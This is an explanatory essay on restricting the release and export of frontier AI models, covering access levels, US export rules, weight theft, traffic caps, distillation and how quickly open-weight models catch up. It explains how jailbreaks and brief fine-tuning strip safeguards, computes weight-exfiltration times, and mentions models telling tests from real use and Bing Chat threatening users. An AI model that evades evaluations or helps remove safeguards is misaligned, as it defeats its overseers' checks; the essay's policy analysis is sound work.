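# When and on what triggers to restrict the release or export of frontier AI models

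## What release, export and restriction mean for an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Most are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help an intruder find them, and similar worries apply to biology and chemistry. Developers and governments therefore sometimes restrict such models. A developer may keep a model to itself or share it with a few partners. A government may ask to test it before launch, require a licence before foreigners can use it, or order it taken offline. How much these measures achieve depends on where the model's files are and who has a copy.

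An AI model's weights, which are stored in files, are the numbers it learned by training on a very large number of examples. They determine what output the model produces from an input, such as a typed question. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained weights in a report that a 2023 executive order required. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, while people without the weights have to go through someone who has them.

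Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and offer hosted access. Users type into a website or an app, or a customer's program sends requests through an API (application programming interface, which lets one piece of software call on another), and they receive only the model's answers. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". People often call these models "open source", but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such releases leave out the training code and data, and that the licences on Meta's Llama models are too restrictive for the term.

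### The range of access

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and researchers have classified the options in between in several ways. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. Staged access differs from the other five because it describes movement along the range over time rather than a position on it. Bengio and colleagues leave it out of their seven-level version and treat staging as a precaution that a developer can take. Four positions cover most of what matters for decisions about restrictions.

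| Position | Who can use the model | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer |
| Trusted partners | Organisations that the developer selects, sometimes with a government's help | The developer, and partners as far as their terms allow | The developer, partner by partner, so long as the weights stay on its servers |
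| Public hosted access | Anyone who accepts the provider's terms | The developer, and customers within limits where it offers fine-tuning | The developer, for one user or for all |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Anyone with a copy | Nobody completely; the developer can only stop offering new downloads |

A developer can control a model in fine detail while the model stays on the developer's servers. This arrangement is usually called structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to the researcher Toby Shevlane. The developer provides the model's capabilities through a controlled interface, where it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. It can suspend a single account, correct a fault for every user at once, or disable a model entirely. In June 2026, a US government order against access by foreign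 nationals led the developer Anthropic to disable its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Some providers let customers make limited changes to a hosted model by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on the customers' own examples. Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The provider still runs the altered version and can turn it off.

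Trusted partners can get different kinds of access to a model. Some get an account on the developer's servers, which gives the developer as much control as it has over any hosted customer, and probably more, because it knows who they are. But a developer can also give selected outsiders the weights themselves, and NTIA mentions vetted researchers as possible recipients. After that, withdrawing the model depends on the recipients keeping their word and on the security of their computers. "Limited release" can mean either arrangement, so it helps to ask which one is meant.

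Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see what users do or stop them. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which distributed its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party can control it. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model, compress it or merge it with others, typically at far lower cost than training a new one. Some developers set conditions on the download or attach a licence that limits use and sharing. People who care about these terms will follow them, but NTIA notes that they can be hard to enforce.

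People who have a model's weights still need computing infrastructure to use them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which is whether a component is available, from access, which depends on whether people have the means to use it. A laptop may be enough for a small model, but the largest models usually need data-centre hardware, much of it rented. A legal demand addressed to cloud companies may therefore reach a good share of a very large model's users but hardly any of a small one's.

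Theft of its weights can also move a model from the first row of the table to the last without any decision by its developer. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Even internal use, the most restricted option, therefore depends on the security of the building and the network.

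Developers usually build in safeguards to stop a model from giving dangerous help, wherever it sits on this range. They may train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that screen questions and answers) and monitor use. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. If a user finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the provider may later block it. Someone who has downloaded the weights does not need a jailbreak, because they can leave off the filters that run beside the model and train it further to remove its refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes how such training can work within minutes, using just dozens of examples.

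### Who can impose a restriction

The developer always makes the first decision, because nobody else has the model yet. Governments act through a few bodies with quite different powers.

- Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the models, test them and choose where on the range of access to place them.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers US export controls and can require a licence before an export.
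- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, as Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported. The government has since given it a new name, which heads NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
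- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and researches safeguards for the British government, on a budget about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, going by the Associated Press report in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.
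- The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, enforces the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models.

In the United States, the power to test AI models and the power to restrict them belong to different agencies. CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary. The NSA's role comes from the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. BIS can impose restrictions, but the law it applies was developed for goods, software and technical information that cross borders. This partly explains why concern about cyberattacks led to an export rule ten days after that order.

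### Release and export

A developer releases a model when it makes the model available to anyone outside the company, whether a dozen partners or the whole public, even if the weights stay on the company's own servers. Export usually means sending something abroad, but US law also covers "deemed exports", which happen when someone shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens. It can apply when a company in California shows controlled source code to an engineer on a temporary work visa.

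A company that opens a website where anyone may use its new model has plainly released the model, but it is harder to say whether it has exported anything. When a user in Lyon types a question, a data centre in Virginia computes the answer and the weights stay where they are. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". On the traditional view of export controls, the controlled item has not moved. On the view behind the June 2026 order, giving the user in Lyon access is an export, and so is giving access to a foreign student in Boston. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm note, calls this extension of the controls to models and to the provision of access to them unprecedented.

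A restriction on shipping weights abroad would leave a hosted service untouched, but a restriction on access by foreign persons covers the website, the API, and even the developer's own foreign staff, so an export rule can restrict internal use too. A provider that knows its customers only by an email address and a payment card cannot readily tell which of them are foreign nationals, and shutting out everyone may be the only sure way to comply.

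Reddie considers it unsettled whether existing law supports the wider reading. Part of the difficulty is that the export regulations use "release" more narrowly than AI developers do. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either orally or in writing. Someone chatting with a hosted model ordinarily sees neither its weights nor its code.

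### When a restriction can begin

A restriction can begin before anyone has observed harm, when a trigger fixed in advance is met, or after harm has occurred. It can apply at five points in a model's life: during training, during internal use, at limited release to partners, at general release, and at the publication of weights. People often confuse these two scales, but they are separate, so a precautionary restriction can come after general release. For example, the order of June 2026 applied to models that the public was already using, and the reason was a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 that might have helped attackers.

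Precaution can apply at any of the five points. Early on, a government could forbid or license certain training runs, or a developer could confine a finished model to its own staff. Later, a developer can offer a model through its servers for years without publishing the weights. The American AI Security Act, a bill now before the US Congress, focuses on the stage just before first release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to every covered model before its initial release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. This requirement would apply without evidence that a particular model had done damage or was likely to. The review could take 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If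 the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

A trigger limits a restriction or review to models that meet a condition written beforehand. Under the executive order of June 2026, the condition is a level of cyber capability, which agencies set and measure through a classified testing process. The developer of a model above that level may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The framework also covers models still under development, so a model can meet the trigger before it is finished.

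A trigger determines when someone must act. How strongly they respond is a separate choice, so a model that meets a trigger can still be released. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with added safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

After a model causes harm, the options for restricting it depend on who holds the weights. A developer that still controls them can halt a training run, withdraw an internal model from staff, end a partner's access or close a public service, and each step ends access for the people concerned. Far fewer options remain once the weights are published. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down the files, which deters many casual users, and the developer can release a safer replacement and hope that people switch. The UK AI Security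 Institute recommends both measures to slow the spread of a harmful model, but accepts that neither can recall the copies people already have.

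## Why copying makes a model different from a physical hazard

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the owner's copy intact, whereas stealing a kilogram of enriched uranium leaves the owner with a kilogram less. This difference weakens the comparisons that people who want controls on AI models often make to nuclear safeguards, the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and US controls on advanced chips. It also matters for governments, because most of what they know about restricting dangerous things comes from physical objects.

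Nuclear accounting detects theft by checking for missing material. A plant's operators record the material they held at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they measure at the end. A shortfall gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency a reason to investigate. The agency's benchmark for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could build a bomb. This method doesn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave every file in place. The developer has to notice the copying while it happens or find traces of it in the logs.

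| | Model weights | Highly enriched uranium | Pathogens | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing beyond storage and bandwidth | An enrichment plant and a long period of work | Low for a trained person with a sample and a laboratory | High, and only a few factories can make the leading ones |
| Detectability | A copy looks like any other large file | Large plants are hard to hide, small shielded amounts are hard to find | A vial gives off no signal | One chip is easy to hide, a large data centre is not |
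| Stock accounting | Counting the known copies cannot rule out others | Operators weigh and measure it, so losses can show up | Counting vials means little, because a trace can regrow | Makers can count chips and record serial numbers |
| Decay | None while someone keeps the file, though newer models overtake it | Negligible on any human timescale | Most samples die without cold storage or a host | Chips fail or fall behind over several years |
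| Recall | Possible only while the developer controls every copy | Possible, if the holder gives it up | Possible for known stocks, but not once an infection spreads | Possible, by seizing them |

Copying has its largest practical effect on recall. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a model that strangers have downloaded. Newer models will overtake a leaked one, and defenders may fix the software flaws it could find, but this offers limited comfort because the leaked model's abilities do not decay.

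### Where the contrast weakens

Pathogens are more like model weights than uranium is, because they also multiply. This makes stocks of them hard to track, and the tracking has failed before. In 2014, US government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, although an international agreement had long restricted the virus to two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia.

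A pathogen's genetic sequence is also data, and people can copy it as easily as any other file. In 2017 news came out that a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Besides the sequence, the team needed a laboratory, a supplier willing to make the DNA, and skills that few people have.

Running a model from its weights also takes equipment. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in July 2026, fill about 1.56 terabytes. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, lists 64 or more accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) for serving Kimi K3. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most people who have it can't run it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below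 the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

This makes hardware a real point of control, and the US chip controls rely on it, but the control is incomplete. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US testing centre's staff downloaded an open-weight model by another Chinese developer, Z.ai, from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers, as any paying cloud customer could. Smaller models also improve quickly. An August 2025 analysis listed in *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's collection of its work on the subject, found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier's performance within a year.

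Running a model also costs little once someone has set it up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this with a simulated attack on a company network, allowing each model up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of a run as about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and the real cost of self-hosting may differ. A chip shortage would still limit how many people can run a large model at once far more than it would stop a determined group from running one.

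### How long a copy takes

The time it takes to copy a model depends on the file size and connection speed. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) at one byte each fills 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. Network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a thief has to transfer 8 × 10¹² bits.

- At 10 gigabits a second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.
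- At 1 megabit a second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

A developer can protect a large model by capping the traffic out of the machines that store its weights. At ten gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, a thief could copy the weights before anyone had read the first alert, but at one megabit a second the thief would have to go unnoticed for three months. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to cap traffic in this way.

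A cap is practical because a chatbot's legitimate output is tiny compared with its weights. A busy service sending a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would use 32 megabits a second. An attacker who used the whole allowance would need about three days to extract the terabyte, and every customer would lose service in the meantime. An attacker who used one per cent of it, hoping that nobody would notice, would need about 290 days.

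Traffic caps protect small models poorly. Even at one megabit a second, copying out a model with eight billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take only about 18 hours. Compression shortens all of these times. A cap also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the model out on a drive.

### How a capability spreads

Outsiders can acquire a model's capabilities by downloading published weights, stealing unpublished ones, training their own model on its answers, or independently working out how to build something comparable. A restriction may block only some of these routes.

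Publication is the fastest of them, and the developer chooses it, giving up the control that hosting allows. Users can then remove a model's safeguards, but in practice they may not have to. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's own tests of recent open-weight models, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards, although it did refuse most openly malicious requests. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.)

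*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It also defines five security levels, based on the strongest attacker a developer's defences could probably withstand.

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional attackers who take opportunities but invest only modest effort in any one target.
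3. Organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the world's leading cyber powers.
5. Top-priority operations by the most capable of those powers.

The top security level is very demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn it into concrete requirements, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Developers also need to improve simpler protections, such as limiting where weights are stored, since each additional copy gives attackers another target. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own machines and laptops, though the speaker expects developers to confine them increasingly to data centres.

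In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a file that users pass directly to one another. This is the best-known leak of model weights, and it did not involve a break-in. LLaMA was modest by today's standards and the leak caused no known catastrophe, but it showed that restricting downloads gives little protection when hundreds of people receive the file, because any one of them can make it public and the developer may never find out who did.

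Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning the smallest LLaMA model into a passable assistant, using 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are a competitor's figures, and they don't establish how much the three companies' models gained.

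A traffic cap does not help against distillation. If each of those 16 million answers ran to a thousand words, they would total roughly 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the trillion-parameter model above, and would have gone out as ordinary customer traffic. Restricting who can use the model does help, because a model that only a few known partners can reach is much harder to distil than one open to anyone with an email address.

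Distillation may also fail to copy dangerous capabilities, because the student can learn only from the answers the teacher gives. If the teacher's safeguards block working exploits, few end up in the training data. This may partly explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. It did far worse on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers checked whether models could run code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 never managed it, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin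 on cyber* also raises distillation as a possible explanation, which is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot AI can check it.

Independent development is the hardest route to close, because a developer can build a similar model without taking anything. Several companies work on similar problems with similar methods, and useful know-how spreads between them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier work on weights to this know-how and finds it harder to contain than weights. It is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can reveal part of it in a short conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen.

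Developers near the frontier can reach the same capability at almost the same time. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests and GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent, but GPT-5.5 led by 71 per cent to 66 on a set of difficult hacking puzzles. An order stopping either company that month would have left the other with a model of broadly similar strength.

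### How long others take to catch up

Nobody can observe how much each of these routes contributes, but several groups have measured their combined result as catch-up time, which is how long it takes until a comparable model is available from another developer or as open weights. Almost all of them measure catch-up by open-weight models. They take an open-weight model, find the first closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between the two releases. They differ in how they decide whether two models' performance is comparable.

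One way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to combine many tests into a single index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch AI's index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in an October 2025 analysis. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, uses an older, fixed index so that new versions of the tests do not distort the comparison. The lags he found since 2024 are mostly between two and six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (December 2026). The Mozilla report instead compared the length of task that models can complete and found a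 lag of 4.4 months.

Government testers run the models themselves. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer such tests.

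CAISI compares models' abilities using a statistical method borrowed from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fits these values to all the results at once. In CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This gap means that if V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 per cent chance. V4 Pro's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old at the time.

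| Source | Open-weight models | What the comparison covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability, and cyber separately | About 6 months, and about 4 on cyber |
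| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Open models in general | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics, December 2026 | Major releases since May 2024 | Older fixed index | About 2 to 6 months |

Estimates of the lag vary more because of the tests than because of the models. By CAISI's reading, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months in its technical paper. The estimated lag was five months on AISI's short cyber tasks and eight on CAISI's full suite.

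CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent to GPT-5.5's 96 on a well-known set of science questions, but 44 to 78 on CAISI's private software-engineering test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern more widely, with public benchmarks understating the gap by almost a factor of two.

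Other errors make open models look worse relative to closed ones. According to the same analysis, outside companies sometimes host open models badly, which would make the models look worse than they are. CAISI avoided this by running the weights itself. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the closed models it used for comparison, so its capability tests measured them at a strength ordinary customers don't get.

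Estimates for single models are imprecise. Epoch AI gives the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which were released more than eight months apart. The four-month average is more reliable than any single comparison behind it, but the difference between four months and five is not meaningful.

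The sources also differ on whether open models are catching up. AISI's estimate of their lag in cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, and its October cyber figure is at the top of AISI's range. Mozilla calculates that the task length open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in little more than a year. That seems a good reason to doubt that the rates will hold, particularly if some of the open models' progress comes from distilling the leading model. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy.

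A more serious problem for anyone deciding on a restriction is that all these measurements are retrospective. They show how long open models took to match earlier closed models, but a government needs to know how long they will take to match today's. The two lags are the same only if progress is steady, and in cyber capability it hasn't been. AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps of April 2026. Three months after those jumps, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack, while the strongest closed models averaged 28.5. That gap is not reassuring, because Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

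The same lag in months also means a larger difference in what models can do when the frontier moves faster. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and more probably six, and remarked that the months are "denser now" than they used to be.

### What a restriction on one developer can delay

If a government stops only one developer from releasing its newest model, and a rival has a similar model ready, as one did in April 2026, customers can get much the same capability within weeks. The restriction then mostly moves business from one company to another. The rival's hosted model will still have safeguards, and its provider can cut off users. A comparable model without those controls arrives later, when someone publishes the weights of one, which takes four to eight months on most current measurements. Tests that rely heavily on public benchmarks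 give estimates of two or three months, but after a sudden jump in capability it could take longer than eight.

The time before open models catch up is measured from when the first developer reaches the capability, not from when the restriction takes effect. If open models are six months behind and the government restricts a model that has been public for four months, about two months remain before they catch up. This assumes that the restricted developer's weights stay secure. A theft, or a leak like LLaMA's, would end that period immediately.

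The form of the restriction also matters. A ban on publishing the weights leaves the hosted service running, so competitors can keep learning from its answers. Limiting the service to a small group of partners prevents that too and probably delays copying for longer, but no one has measured by how much.

The value of the delay depends on how people use it. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Repairs help only once they reach users. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet shipped to users into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. A six-month delay is much more useful to a browser maker that can update its users automatically than to a hospital whose equipment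 needs a technician's visit for each update.

These figures are weak evidence about biology. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other fields, and the general indexes do not measure biological capability separately. A vaccine or a system for screening DNA orders could also take far longer to put in place than a software patch, so a delay that is useful against cyberattacks might be too short to help against biological attacks. A restriction on every developer near the frontier would create a longer delay, but some of those developers are in the United States and others are in China, so no single government can restrict them all.

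## Whether to restrict before harm or wait for evidence

Restricting a frontier model can give a government some months before comparable models appear elsewhere, but the government usually has to decide before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't try to resolve the dilemma.

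Some people want governments to restrict models before any harm occurs if the harm could be severe and permanent. Others would wait for evidence of harm and focus on monitoring and defence. A third group would agree now on what evidence should lead to a restriction, and act when that evidence appears. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can undo a release and how much we would learn from a delay.

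### The case for acting early

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy and has weak and strong versions. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government may still decide that a measure costs too much. The strong version appears in the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity.

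Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a government could delay a model's release without proof that the model would cause harm. Under the strong version, the developer would have to prove the model safe first. No developer can do this for a general-purpose model, because tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out for certain. Taken literally, the strong version would therefore ban new frontier models. Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

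Economists have a better argument for acting early. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed decisions such as whether to build on wild land. People who leave a valley alone this year can still flood it for a dam next year, but they can't undo the flooding. If they expect to learn something useful before then, waiting has extra value because it preserves a choice they may turn out to want. A project can therefore look worthwhile on today's best estimate and still be worth postponing, even for someone who cares only about the average result and not about risk.

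This argument applies well to publishing a model's weights, since a developer can delay publication but can't reverse it. It applies less well to hosted models, which the provider can switch off. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse in practice. A company that loses customers to a rival during a six-month ban may not get them back, and a government may be slow to give up a new power.

The prospect of learning more doesn't always favour caution, either. In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied a harm that builds up with consumption, as pollution does. A society that expects to understand such a risk better soon may reasonably consume more today, because it can cut back later if the risk proves serious. Whether it should depends on its attitude to risk. For a common family of preferences, the prospect of learning more justifies consuming less today only if people's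 prudence (how strongly uncertainty makes them save for the future) is more than twice their aversion to risk.

People who want to wait for evidence also assume that it will appear if the danger is real. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published its cause. Researchers tend to study effects that are easy to measure. A clean record can also mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. And many AI researchers work for, or take money from, the companies that regulation would affect.

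Casper and colleagues compare some calls for evidence-based AI policy to the tobacco industry's old habit of asking for more research. They point out that one such call, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but an argument for waiting can be sound even if the person making it has a financial interest.

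Casper and colleagues' proposal is more moderate than the comparison suggests. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Food law, for example, bans some ingredients (substantive) and requires nutrition labels (process). They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because requiring developers to register models, assess their risks or report incidents would produce the missing evidence at fairly low cost. Of the fifteen such measures they list, by their count the United States and the United Kingdom each had only one fully in place in February 2025, a government institute for AI.

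This argument gives little direct support to a ban on releasing a model, because a ban is a substantive rule. It gives much stronger support to requiring developers to test their models and report the results before release. Developers may fear that these requirements would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

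### The case for waiting

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including restriction. A strict drug regulator keeps harmful medicines off the market, but it also keeps helpful ones from patients. If the regulator had to avoid every possible harm, it could neither approve a drug nor refuse it. The principle seems clear only because people tend to look at one risk and ignore the others. Similarly, if a government withholds an AI model that is good at finding software flaws, banks and hospitals lose a way to find flaws in their own systems, and attackers may get a similar model elsewhere.

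This seems to me a decisive objection to the strong version. The weak version avoids it because it lets governments weigh the harm a precaution might do. Sunstein himself has defended a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided governments also consider its downsides.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that governments can do this weighing for advanced AI. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, they say that estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) is "not meaningful" because there are no past cases to calibrate against. They conclude that governments should not adopt drastic policies based on such guesses.

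In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, over nonproliferation, which would keep powerful models in a few hands. They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce as the knowledge spreads and the cost of building models falls, and that it would make everyone depend on a few gatekeepers. They also think many defences work better outside the model. A request for a persuasive email may look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a scammer, but an email filter can block a fraudulent message whoever wrote it.

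Unlike a restriction on one developer, resilience also protects people against stolen and rival models. But it takes time to build, and a temporary restriction is one way to get that time. Resilience also helps less against a harm from which people can't recover. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can calculate the probability of such a harm from past data, but this uncertainty doesn't make the probability low.

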